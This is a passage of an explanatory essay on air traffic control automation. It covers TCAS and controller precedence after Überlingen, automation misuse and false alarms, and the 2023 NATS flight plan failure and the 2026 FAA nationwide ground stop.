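| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | 0 ft | 1,100 ft |

The Boeing's captain could not tell whether the Tupolev would climb or descend. If it climbed, he did better to descend, and if it descended, he did better to stay level. It was a dark night, his copilot had just left for the lavatory, and he had 36 seconds. When both crews know and follow the same rule, they don't have to guess.

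That argument would support "always obey the controller" just as well, so we need other reasons to choose TCAS. The two TCAS units have already coordinated opposite directions, whereas a controller has to speak to the crews one at a time and may address the wrong one, as in Japan. TCAS can also act when the controller hasn't noticed the danger.

TCAS also has fresher data than the controller. It recalculates the time to closest approach every second, while Zurich's radar display updated every 12 seconds. Between updates, the two aircraft came about 2.4 nautical miles closer together. At 21:35:12 the display showed the Boeing at 35,900 feet, close enough to its assigned height to look normal. The next update, the first to show the descent, came eight seconds before the collision.

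A fixed rule will sometimes be wrong. For example, TCAS may direct an aircraft to descend when the controller knows that a glider without a transponder is just below it. The BFU therefore recommended that pilots should not have to follow an advisory if doing so would endanger the aircraft. Terrain warnings also take priority over advisories. But the BFU argued that a crew normally has no better information than TCAS. At night and at high altitude, pilots who can see another aircraft's lights still can't reliably judge its height or path.

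### Do pilots comply?

The only broad figures on compliance come from an earlier study reported in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011). Pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently in 64% of cases, and in the opposite direction in 23%, which leaves only 13% for full compliance.

Partial compliance is usually tolerable. A crew that takes ten seconds to react instead of five loses 125 of the 700 feet. Going the wrong way is far more dangerous, especially if only one crew does it. If each of two crews had an independent 23% chance of going the wrong way, exactly one would do so in 35% of encounters (2 × 0.23 × 0.77). Both would in another 5%, and their aircraft would still move apart.

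That is probably much too pessimistic for two airliners at cruising height. Some pilots in the study may have been flying under visual rules, able to see the other aircraft and avoid it themselves. The figures are also old, and airlines have put more effort into training since Überlingen. Still, the figures are a reason to doubt that a written rule is enough.

Pilots hesitate partly because some advisories are unhelpful. TCAS projects each aircraft's path in a straight line, without accounting for the height at which the crew intend to level off. Suppose an airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute and will level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. If it is 1,750 feet below 35 seconds before the two pass, the projection puts them at the same height, and TCAS may issue an advisory even though both crews are doing what they should. Katz and colleagues report a high rate of nuisance alerts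 as traffic has grown, especially near airports where pilots are separating themselves by eye.

The wording of alerts also matters. Pilots occasionally responded to "adjust vertical speed, adjust" by climbing or descending faster instead of more slowly. The 2008 version replaced this with "level off, level off", which is much harder to misunderstand.

Even with imperfect compliance, the safety record is good. Jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, or about one every nine years at current traffic levels. The rate has fallen nearly a hundredfold since 1970. Radar, transponders and training improved over the same period, so the decline isn't all due to TCAS, but simulations suggest that fitting it to one of the two aircraft in an encounter cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about eight.

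### Should controllers see the advisories?

At Überlingen, the controller repeated his instruction seven seconds after TCAS had advised the opposite, because he didn't know about the advisory. ICAO's procedures already required controllers not to interfere once a pilot reported following an advisory, but the Boeing's crew couldn't report theirs until 23 seconds after receiving it, and he didn't hear them. The BFU recommended that ICAO develop a way to send advisories automatically to controllers' screens.

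The benefit would depend on timing. A message that arrived with Zurich's radar updates could be up to 12 seconds late, though one broadcast directly by the aircraft could be faster. A message could not have stopped the controller's first instruction, which came before the advisory, but it might have stopped the second. He would also have had to be looking at the screen, and he soon turned back to the delayed airliner.

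Showing advisories on controllers' screens could also leave them unsure whether they are still responsible for an aircraft. Under ICAO's procedures, a controller stops being responsible for separating an aircraft once it leaves its clearance to follow an advisory. The screen shows the manoeuvre TCAS has generated, which the pilots may not be flying. A controller who sees "climb" beside an aircraft that is still descending has to decide whether the crew are slow, disobedient or about to comply. Speaking up could help the crew or interrupt them at a critical moment. Controllers would therefore need a simple rule to go with the display, such as giving that aircraft no further vertical instructions until its crew report that the conflict is over.

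### What ACAS X changes

The designers of TCAS wrote its logic as a large collection of if-then rules. Changing one rule can affect the number of collisions and false alarms in ways that are hard to predict, so even small improvements need extensive analysis. Its successor, ACAS X, starts from a model of how encounters develop and penalties for the outcomes its designers want to avoid.

Suppose the designers set the penalty for a collision at 1,000 times the penalty for an unnecessary alert. An alert is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a collision by more than 0.1 percentage points. Using a method called dynamic programming, a computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. One possible action is to wait a second and see what happens. This method makes the trade-off between safety and nuisance alerts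 explicit, but people still have to choose the penalties. Researchers have also built neural-network versions.

ACAS X also weights a range of possible positions and speeds for the other aircraft, while TCAS uses a single best estimate of where it is. This kind of model can also allow for pilots who respond late. ACAS X can use more sources of data, including radar and cameras that detect aircraft without transponders. Versions for drones can recommend turns as well as climbs and descents.

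ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, uses the same vertical advisories as TCAS. Fewer nuisance alerts should make pilots more willing to comply, but they still have to carry out the manoeuvre themselves, and one crew can follow the controller while the other follows the machine. ACAS X therefore needs the precedence rule as much as TCAS did.

### Who should decide minutes ahead?

The case for obeying TCAS depends heavily on how little time is left. In the half-minute before it received a resolution advisory, the Tupolev turned 10 degrees to correct its heading. At 480 knots, a turn of that size puts an aircraft about 0.8 miles from its straight-line projection after 35 seconds and about 7 miles from it after five minutes, which is more than the normal minimum separation. A system that decides minutes ahead needs data on the aircraft's route and clearance, and on the weather and other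 traffic that might make its crew ask for something different.

The consequences of obeying a mistaken instruction also depend on how far ahead it is given. An unnecessary TCAS manoeuvre typically moves an aircraft 300 to 500 feet from its assigned height before the crew return to it. A mistaken reroute ten minutes ahead can create a new conflict in the next sector. But there is time to question the reroute, so giving one side automatic priority is less urgent than when only 35 seconds remain.

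If software separated aircraft alongside a controller, everyone would still need to know who was in charge at any moment. With TCAS, the crew's duty to follow the machine begins with a resolution advisory and ends with the announcement "clear of conflict". Without an equally clear handover, two crews could again act on different instructions.

The Überlingen accident also offers some support for giving software a larger role earlier. Karlsruhe's conflict alert detected the danger 25 seconds before the last moment when a normal descent would have preserved the minimum separation. A program authorised to issue the descent clearance itself would not have needed a working telephone. But it would also have acted on false alarms, moving aircraft that were in no danger, and we can't estimate from one accident how often that would happen.

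## Do controllers rely on automation too much or too little?

Pilots must follow a TCAS advisory, but controllers have more freedom with their own tools. They decide whether to trust a route that a program suggests, and how carefully to keep looking for problems when the display shows no alerts. Researchers have studied both decisions for decades, mostly with students in laboratories and only occasionally with working controllers, and the two groups don't always behave alike.

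### Misuse and disuse

The usual terms for relying on automation too much and too little, "misuse" and "disuse", come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). Misuse leads people to monitor automation poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse often occurs because false alarms have discouraged people from using the automation.

A tower controller would misuse ASDE-X if she took the absence of an alert as proof that a runway was clear. She would have been wrong on the night of the LaGuardia collision, because the system could not track the fire trucks properly. An en route controller would disuse conflict alert if, after a string of false warnings, she assumed the next one was false too and didn't check it.

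Psychologists further divide misuse into complacency and automation bias. Complacency means checking a system less because it has worked well for a long time. Automation bias means giving the computer's output more weight than other evidence, as when a controller sends a clearance the computer suggests even though the radar picture shows a problem.

A controller can rely on the same tool both too little and too much during one shift. She might dismiss half of its warnings and still assume that there is no conflict whenever it doesn't issue one.

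### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that misuse, which can look like laziness, results from the job that automation leaves to people. She was a psychologist writing mainly about process plants, where designers saw operators as unreliable and tried to remove them. The designers automated what they could, which left operators to watch the system and take over when it went wrong.

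People are bad at monitoring automation. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

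If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check its reasoning as it works. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This is a particular problem in air traffic control. The National Research Council lists predicting complex flight paths among the things controllers do badly, and a controller supervising a program that predicts conflicts would have to rely on that skill to check it.

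Taking over from the automation is even harder, because skills fade without practice, especially fine timing. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of what the system is doing. Bainbridge reports that plant operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

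Suppose a program has handled the routine conflicts in a sector for a year, then passes the controller a problem involving five aircraft near a thunderstorm. One crew has already refused a climb, and another has asked to turn left around the storm. The controller would know this if she had been giving the clearances. Instead, she has to find it out while the aircraft close on one another, in traffic that takes more skill than usual to handle.

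The loss of skill can take a generation to show up. Bainbridge noted that former manual operators were running the automated plants of her day, using skills their successors would never get the chance to learn. A six-month trial of an automated system with experienced controllers could likewise go well because of skills that controllers would no longer develop once the system was permanent.

Bainbridge also describes an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the plant to manual. She connects this to the value people place on their skills, which give them status and the confidence that they can take over. The same job can therefore make people complacent when little is happening, but also lead them to switch the automation off when they are unsupervised.

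This argument is supported by examples, mostly from industrial plants. Experiments can test whether controllers behave this way.

### Controllers with an aid that makes mistakes

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced, fully qualified controllers a program that detected conflicts between aircraft. The experiments simulated Free Flight, a proposal for pilots to share responsibility for decisions with controllers. In the first experiment, the program was reliable, and the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In the second, the program was inaccurate, and the controllers were worse at detecting one particular conflict with it than without it.

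This is good evidence of misuse among professionals, because these controllers could find the conflict on their own and did worse with the program's help. But the comparison rests on a single conflict in a simulator, so we can't infer from it how often the same thing would happen in a working sector.

The kind of mistake an aid makes also seems to matter. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the FAA, pooled 12 experiments that compared people working with and without an imperfect aid. Only one of the 12 used certified controllers on an air traffic task. The study measured the benefit as an effect size, the difference in average performance divided by the spread in people's results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. An aid that missed a third of the events but never gave a false alarm had an effect of 0.07, which is practically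 nothing. An aid that caught every event but was wrong in a quarter of its alerts had an effect of 0.49.

When students flew a simulated aircraft with an aid that was right 60% of the time and erred by giving false alarms, their performance on secondary tasks fell by more than two on the same scale. When the errors were misses instead, the results were mixed and not statistically significant. The students' aid was less accurate and their task was different, so expertise may not fully explain why their results differed from the controllers'. Still, anyone who used the students' results to design a tool for controllers might suppress too many warnings and let more conflicts through.

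Across all 12 experiments, an aid began to help once it was right about 65% of the time. This figure is far too unreliable to use as a standard, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 72% and the largest benefits came from students doing an artificial visual search. Rein and colleagues point out that experienced controllers already perform at a high level, so even an aid that is right 80% or 90% of the time might make their performance worse.

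### Do failures hurt more when the computer does more?

If Bainbridge is right, a more capable system should improve normal work and make its failures harder to handle. A 2014 meta-analysis tested this on 18 experiments that each compared different degrees of automation. It ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated rank with performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 that it worsened with every step. The average was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand.

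People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall. The harm seemed most likely when systems moved from analysing information to choosing actions, the second and third of Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages of automation. In air traffic control, this means moving from pointing out a conflict to proposing a clearance that solves it, which EUROCONTROL hopes to do with ARGOS.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that these results provide little evidence about professionals, because only four of the 18 experiments tested people other than students. They compare those four with their own experiment on nuclear plant operators. The table shows the effects of more automation in each case.

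| Participants | Simulation | Routine work | After a breakdown | Awareness of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, outside their own specialism | Commercial simulator, complex scenarios | Worse | No result | No clear effect |
| Active-duty military personnel | Laboratory simulator, futuristic scenarios | No clear effect | No result | No clear effect |
| En route controllers (Metzger and Parasuraman) | Medium-fidelity simulator, several tasks at once | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
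| Airline pilots | Full simulator, complex scenarios | Better | No result | No result |
| Licensed nuclear plant operators | Full simulator, complex scenarios | No clear effect | No result | Better |

The pattern in which automation improves routine performance but worsens performance after it fails hardly appears here. The plant operators became more aware of the situation as automation increased, the opposite of what the meta-analysis would predict. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that designers of safety-critical systems should not count on the pattern, and that ranking systems by "level of automation" may be the wrong way to think about them.

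They make a strong case against applying the students' results to controllers, but the table doesn't show that professionals are safe from the problem. Only one of the five experiments, the one with controllers, has a result for performance after a breakdown. The meta-analysis recorded no clear effect there, even though Metzger and Parasuraman found that controllers were worse at detecting one conflict with the inaccurate aid, possibly because the meta-analysis covered complete breakdowns. An aid that keeps running while it gives wrong results may be more dangerous, because nothing prompts the controller to take over.

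### Why most warnings of a rare event are false

Disuse has a mathematical cause as well as a psychological one. Suppose that 1 pair of aircraft in 10,000 is heading for a conflict, and that a warning program catches 99% of these pairs and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Out of a million pairs, 100 are heading for a conflict, and the program catches 99 of them. It also flags about 5,000 harmless pairs. The controller therefore gets about 5,100 warnings, and just under 2% of them are true.

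In symbols, if *b* is the share of pairs in conflict (the base rate), *h* the share of conflicts that the program catches, and *f* the share of harmless pairs that it flags, the share of warnings that are true is

*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Catching every conflict would hardly change the share of warnings that are true, because it would add only one true warning to the 5,100 warnings. Cutting false flags tenfold, to 0.05% of harmless pairs, would raise that share to about 17%. For half of the warnings to be true, the program could flag only about 1 harmless pair in 10,000.

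Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of such a program. It judges 99.5% of pairs correctly, but a program that never gave a warning would judge 99.99% of them correctly.

Rein and colleagues calculated comparable figures for the FAA's conflict probe, which looks up to 20 minutes ahead. Controllers resolve most real conflicts before they happen, so FAA engineers created more by shifting recorded flights from the Washington en route centre in time. They examined about 17,000 pairs of flights that came within 25 miles horizontally and 4,000 feet vertically. The existing probe caught about 92% of the conflicts in good time and flagged about 8% of the other pairs, which meant roughly nine false warnings for every true one. With the best settings the engineers tried, the ratio fell to four to one.

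These rates imply that about 1 pair in 100 was in conflict. The improved probe judged 96% of all pairs correctly, but a probe that never warned would have scored 99%. Without credit for correctly ignoring harmless pairs, the improved probe's score falls to 19%. The FAA's researchers did not know which score was fairer, because a controller would barely consider many of the pairs that the probe correctly ignored.

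False warnings had already limited the probe's usefulness. At the time, its warnings appeared only on the second controller's display, where a controller working alone might rarely look. The FAA was considering adding them to the main radar display, but controllers generally thought too many were false, and the researchers worried that the warnings would be distracting.

### Do controllers stop listening?

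*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) tested whether false alarms lead controllers to ignore later alerts in live traffic, known as the "cry wolf" effect. The study examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities to see whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course or altitude in response, and how quickly.

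Of these alerts, 47% were false. That is far better than having only 2% turn out to be true, partly because conflict alert predicts only two or three minutes ahead, and much less can change in that time. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

This suggests that controllers used conflict alert much as its designers intended, as a check on their own scanning. It is also the best evidence here on everyday behaviour, because the controllers were handling real traffic rather than taking part in an experiment. But with only five facilities to compare, a modest effect would be easy to miss. Also, even with a 47% false alert rate, about half the alerts are real, so controllers have good reason to check them.

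Other estimates are higher. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of en route conflict alerts, 44% of conflict alerts near airports, and 91% of en route warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisances. They based these estimates on how long the alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded. This method could count an alert as a nuisance when the danger was real but the controller had already dealt with it, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 47%.

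The worst case comes from upper airspace in West Africa. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts over 11 months, and experts judged 313 of them false. That is about one alert a day, with a real one roughly every five or six months. We can't take reassurance from Wickens and colleagues' finding when the false-alarm rate is this high. Controllers there had other tools for anticipating conflicts, including warnings when an aircraft left its route or cleared level. But the conflict alert could share its sound with other alarms, and the paper warns that controllers may come to disregard them all.

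In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, student pilots in a laboratory performed a tracking task similar to flying while a display warned them of other traffic. As false alerts increased, the pilots complied with fewer alerts and got better at tracking. Ignoring the alerts was partly a sensible choice, since it left them more attention for tracking. Controllers don't face quite the same choice, because watching traffic is their main task. That may explain the difference between the two groups as well as experience does.

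### Why would a controller turn down good advice?

Controllers may resist a program's suggested clearances even when the suggestions are sound. Suppose two airliners are on crossing paths, and the program suggests turning the first to pass behind the second. The controller was planning to have the second climb 1,000 feet. Either would work, but she has already checked the climb against the rest of her traffic and would have to repeat that check for the turn.

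In that situation, rejecting the advice can be reasonable. Bainbridge observed that people react more slowly and coordinate their actions less well when they follow advice than when they plan the whole sequence of actions themselves. She cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

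In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) explored whether controllers would more readily accept automation that adapts to the individual. "Strategic conformance" is the match between the computer's way of solving a problem and the person's own. In a simulation by Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn, 16 controllers received advice that either matched or departed from their own style. The controllers did not know that the advice came from recorded human solutions rather than a program. The matching advice was a disguised replay of the controller's own earlier solutions, and the rest replayed a colleague's.

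Controllers accepted advice more often when it matched their own solution than when it matched a colleague's. They also rated it more highly and responded to it faster. The colleague was also a professional, so poor quality is unlikely to explain the difference. Some of the resistance to automated advice may therefore have little to do with computers. Controllers might be just as reluctant to take over another controller's plan halfway through.

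Designers could respond by having the program learn each controller's habits. That would make its advice easier to check but less useful for catching the controller's mistakes. If she tends to overlook slow overtaking conflicts, a program that imitates her might overlook them too. A program that solves the problem differently is more annoying, but more likely to catch what she has missed. Personalized advice could also complicate shift changes, because the next controller would inherit a plan built around someone else's preferences.

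### Explanations and acceptance

Another response is to have the program show how it reaches its decisions. Bainbridge argued that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods, criteria and a speed that they can follow, even if other methods work better. Otherwise, a controller who disagrees with the computer can't find where its reasoning differs from hers.

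Explanations can make controllers more likely to accept advice without improving their decisions. Suppose a program gives 100 suggestions, of which 90 are good. Without explanations, controllers accept 72 of the good ones and 3 of the bad ones. With explanations, they accept 85 of the good ones and 8 of the bad ones. Acceptance rises from 75% to 93%, which would look like a success in a trial report, but controllers also accept nearly three times as many bad suggestions. Whether the 13 extra good suggestions are worth the 5 extra bad ones depends on the consequences of accepting a bad one and on how well controllers would have solved the problems themselves.

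These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a useful experiment would have to include some wrong advice and report separately how often controllers accepted the right and the wrong suggestions. It would also need to put controllers under time pressure. A paragraph of reasons might help a flow manager who has an hour to decide, but a controller with two minutes and 14 other aircraft may not finish reading it.

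A short explanation that names the assumption most likely to be wrong would probably be more useful. For example, "assumes the second aircraft levels off at 34,000 feet" gives the controller something to check on the display or ask the pilots.

### What might keep reliance in proportion?

The simplest remedy is to give fewer false warnings. The FAA's new settings for the conflict probe roughly doubled the share of warnings that were true, in both the Washington traffic and a second set from Chicago. Fewer false warnings should reduce disuse, but they could also increase misuse if controllers assume that the program catches everything. Alarm design also matters, but as recently as 2020 the FAA had no human-factors handbook on building alerts into air traffic systems or training people to use them.

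Programs could also show how certain their predictions are. The conflict probe already does this crudely, with a red number if it predicts that two aircraft will lose separation and a yellow one if only the margins around their predicted positions overlap. Rein and colleagues suggest that controllers would find the ratio of false to true warnings easy to understand, and that training on a tool's strengths and weaknesses might help even if the tool itself got no better. Their 12 experiments can't test this because the researchers told all the participants that the aid was imperfect, which left no uninformed group for comparison.

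The case for practising failures is stronger, because people can't learn to handle something they never see. Creating extra failures in the live system would be a mistake because, as Bainbridge points out, operators would stop trusting it. A simulator avoids that problem. But nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so she recommends teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems instead of a fixed response to each known one. She also doubts that it makes sense to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

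To prevent loss of skill, Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise in a simulator if that isn't possible. This follows directly from her diagnosis, but she reports no trial of it. Practising by hand also becomes harder as an agency comes to trust the automation more. If a program allows 25 aircraft in a sector where a controller alone can manage 15, the controller can practise by hand only in light traffic, which won't prepare her for a busy afternoon. The agency would have to limit traffic during practice or pay for a good simulator and the time to use it. Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. The training budgets for these systems also look the easiest to cut.

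Another approach is to reverse the roles, so that the controller decides and the computer checks. The conflict probe allows this through trial planning, in which a controller tests a clearance for future conflicts before giving it. She keeps solving problems herself, which maintains her skills and her awareness of the traffic, and the program checks her plan instead of offering one that might clash with it. A false warning also distracts her less, because it concerns a clearance she is already thinking about. But she still has to work out every clearance, so the sector can handle only as much traffic as she can.

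## What happens when the automation fails and people must take over?

A controller who works out every clearance herself can carry on if her conflict probe stops. When a program does more of the work, people have more to take over if it fails, and they must do so while aircraft are still flying. Failures in Britain in August 2023 and in the United States in November 2026 held up traffic across each country, but neither led to a collision. In both cases, controllers lost some of their data but did not have to take over from a program, because they were already separating the aircraft themselves.

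### Stop the departures first

When automation fails, flow managers first restrict departures, because aircraft on the ground can wait safely. They stop departures altogether, which the FAA calls a ground stop, or limit them to a certain number an hour. They also reduce the flow into the affected airspace by rerouting flights or asking neighbouring centres to hold them. Controllers land the aircraft already in the air or guide them into airspace where the systems still work. Until the automation is restored, staff do its work by hand, and traffic returns only as fast as they can manage it.

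Stopping departures gives little immediate relief. If a system fails at noon, an aircraft that left at 11:55 on a two-hour flight will need controllers until 13:55. NATS, the company that runs en route control over the United Kingdom, can restrict only flights that depart from Europe and neighbouring regions, so long flights from America and Asia keep arriving.

The fallback therefore has to last until the aircraft in the air have landed. In Britain, the controllers' computer system stores flight data for the next four hours, but the data goes out of date as aircraft change speed, route or height, and somebody has to type in the changes. According to NATS' own investigation of the 2023 failure, some of its staff expected restrictions only near the end of the four hours. NATS told investigators that its staff would fall behind on typing in changes after about two hours, however much data the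 system had stored.

### One flight plan from Los Angeles

At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday, NATS' control centre at Swanwick received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Software there picks out the British part of each route and passes it to the controllers' system. An independent panel's report for the Civil Aviation Authority, *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), traces what went wrong.

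A route is a list of waypoints, which are named positions on the map. EUROCONTROL adds waypoints to each plan before sending it on, so the software had both the airline's original list and a longer one. It found where the flight would enter British airspace, then searched the longer list for the exit. It rejected the first two candidates, SITET and ETRAT, because they were not in the airline's list. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The airline's list did include DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software accepted the match, so the flight appeared to leave British airspace long before entering it.

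Because this made no sense, the software shut itself down, as designed, to keep bad data away from controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan and shut down too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software on identical hardware, so it gave effectively no protection against a software fault. NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, said it was mainly meant to cover hardware failures.

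The flight plan was valid, and NATS found that it could cause trouble only if six conditions coincided. The software had processed more than 15 million plans in almost five years without all six occurring together. By the arithmetic used earlier for test flights, that record could show with 95% confidence only that such failures happened less than once in 5 million plans, or less than once in about 20 months at the same rate of traffic.

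Bad luck and omissions in the software both contributed to the failure. NATS had described how to handle duplicate waypoints in a design guide, but the manufacturer's programmers left that step out. In June 2024, NATS discovered that the original 2018 version would have coped anyway, because a separate check would have sent the strange plan to a person and let the software carry on with the others. That check disappeared when the manufacturer rewrote much of the software in 2021 for a change to Scottish airspace. The Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator, did not audit the rewrite because it considered a significant safety risk unlikely.

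NATS defended the shutdown by arguing that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. The panel thought the system should have set the bad plan aside. The 2018 version is good evidence for the panel's view, since it would have done roughly that. If the system sets a plan aside, the aircraft might call a controller who has no data on it, but stopping all processing creates the same risk for hundreds of aircraft.

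### Sixty plans an hour

The software processed 700 to 800 flight plans in a busy hour. With both copies of it down, staff at Swanwick could enter about 60 an hour, less than a tenth as many. They had seven terminals, which were intended for correcting the few plans that the software rejected.

| Local time | What happened | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both copies of the software stop | No limit |
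| 11:00 | First restrictions take effect | 360 |
| 11:47 | The on-call specialist reaches the site | 360 |
| 12:30 | Stored flight data is about to run out | 60 |
| 12:39 | Engineers contact the manufacturer | 60 |
| 12:58 | They begin to isolate the faulty plan | 60 |
| 13:00 | Restrictions reach their tightest | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 15:24–18:03 | NATS lifts the restrictions in stages | Rising to normal |

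At its lowest, the limit on flights was half of what the staff could type. They spent the rest of their effort updating the data on aircraft already flying, which had priority because controllers needed it to be accurate.

The repair took hours because of a loop between two systems that each worked as designed. The message system that fed flight plans to the software kept each plan at the front of its queue until it received confirmation that the plan had been processed. It never received confirmation for the Los Angeles flight, so every time the engineers reconnected the software, it received the same plan and shut down again. The on-call specialist was at home for the holiday and had to drive in to restart the hardware, which didn't help either. The manufacturer, which understood how the two systems interacted, was first called more than four hours after the failure. It estimates that it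 found the solution within 30 minutes of that call.

The fallback kept aircraft safely apart but did poorly at keeping them moving. NATS checked its radar records and safety reports and found no safety events caused by the failure. About 75% of planned flights still operated, but the panel reported that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and put the likely total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

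NATS estimated that about 200 extra typists, on duty around the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, could do 80% of the software's work for £10.75 million a year. On cost alone, they would pay for themselves if they prevented a failure this expensive every seven to nine years. That frequency is conceivable, since NATS' previous major outage was in December 2014, but typists would help only with failures of this kind. NATS also argued that so much manual entry would produce too many errors to be safe. The panel accepted the objections on cost and safety but wanted NATS to look for cheaper ways of keeping more traffic moving.

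### A backup that was already broken

The American failures of autumn 2026 began in the telecommunications network that carries radio calls and radar data. On 21 September a circuit blew at the Philadelphia facility that handles traffic for Newark airport. Officials tried to switch to the backup line and found that a construction crew had accidentally cut it, according to WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed an Amtrak crew, but Reuters later reported that it was from New Jersey Transit. The FAA paused flights in the Northeast, including at JFK and LaGuardia.

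A spare line protects traffic only if somebody knows that it works. Suppose, using invented figures, that builders cut a line once every five years on average. If engineers test it once a year, a cut will go unnoticed for about six months on average, and the line will be dead roughly 10% of the time. If an alarm reports the cut at once and repairs take a day, the line will be dead about 0.05% of the time. The 200-fold difference comes entirely from monitoring and repair.

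### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The second, much larger failure began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, when data became unstable at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres. The problem then spread to several approach control facilities. About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had overwhelmed the network's older equipment, according to FAA figures reported by MeriTalk. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working.

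About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA stopped departures (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*). The order kept all departing traffic on the ground, and officials would decide on inbound international flights case by case (quoted in Daleo, *FAA Orders National Ground Stop*). Domestic flights already in the air could continue. Controllers used the radios and radar that still worked, and the FAA said every aircraft landed safely (IBTimes UK, *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*).

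IBTimes UK puts the order at 3:54 p.m., but Daleo quotes a controller in Minneapolis announcing the stop ten minutes earlier and one in Seattle shortly after 3:30. Either way, the FAA acted much faster than NATS, which took almost two and a half hours to impose its first restrictions. The FAA had good reason to move faster, because American controllers were losing live radio and radar, whereas NATS began with hours of reliable stored data. Duffy made the decision before anyone knew the cause. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026), FAA administrator Bryan Bedford later told Congress that Duffy's instruction was to act if they were not completely sure it was safe.

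Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m., after L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blocked traffic from two sites and the network stabilised. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day but did not attribute all of them to the ground stop.

### What caused the flood?

On 30 November, L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, the devices that direct data through a network. It said the incompatibility, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre on one circuit, had set off the flood of messages. It asked the router's manufacturer for a software change.

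Bedford gave Congress a different emphasis the next day. An L3Harris technician had failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, and came back on 13 November. He didn't realise that the fibre line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself properly. According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, Bedford said that the technician "ultimately forced it through", which set off a cascade on a backup copper line that flooded the network.

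The two accounts are compatible, since a forced configuration could have started the flood and an incompatibility could have let it grow. But Bedford's version leaves more unexplained. A second new router, in place for about three weeks at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, also began flooding the network. A design problem common to both routers might explain that, but a faulty line in Arkansas doesn't.

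Everyone involved also had an interest in avoiding blame. Hanson (2026) reported in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the router's maker said its device had "functioned as it was configured by the installer". Hanson also noted that the FAA's own questions-and-answers page, dated 15 November, still described the root cause as under investigation. On 2 December, Duffy told senators that L3Harris technicians had misconfigured the router but acknowledged that the FAA should have supervised the work better, according to CBS News' *Problems at FAA run far deeper than what was blamed*. Bedford's findings came from a preliminary analysis that officials were still evaluating.

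Some people suspected SMART, an AI-assisted planning tool that recommends route and schedule changes to reduce congestion. The FAA had extended it to all 22 en route centres on 10 November, three days before the failure. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) quotes a statement from its maker, Air Space Intelligence, denying any connection. The FAA also rejected the claim, according to Barrientos's *Three Days After Expanding Its SMART Planning Platform Nationwide* (2026). On the day of the failure, the homeland security secretary saw no initial sign of a link but said that officials were looking into one, according to Carr's *Could the FAA's AI Rollout be Connected to the National Ground Stop?* The later explanations from the FAA and L3Harris concern routers and lines and do not point to SMART.

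At least 68 earlier router installations had also gone without trouble, according to HeadTopics' *FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford Faces Lawmakers Over Historic Ground Stop*. With 95% confidence, 68 successes rule out only a failure rate above about 4%. FedScoop reported plans to convert more than 3,600 routers, so even if one installation in 1,000 went this badly, the programme would cause three or four such failures.

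### Why better automation can weaken the fallback

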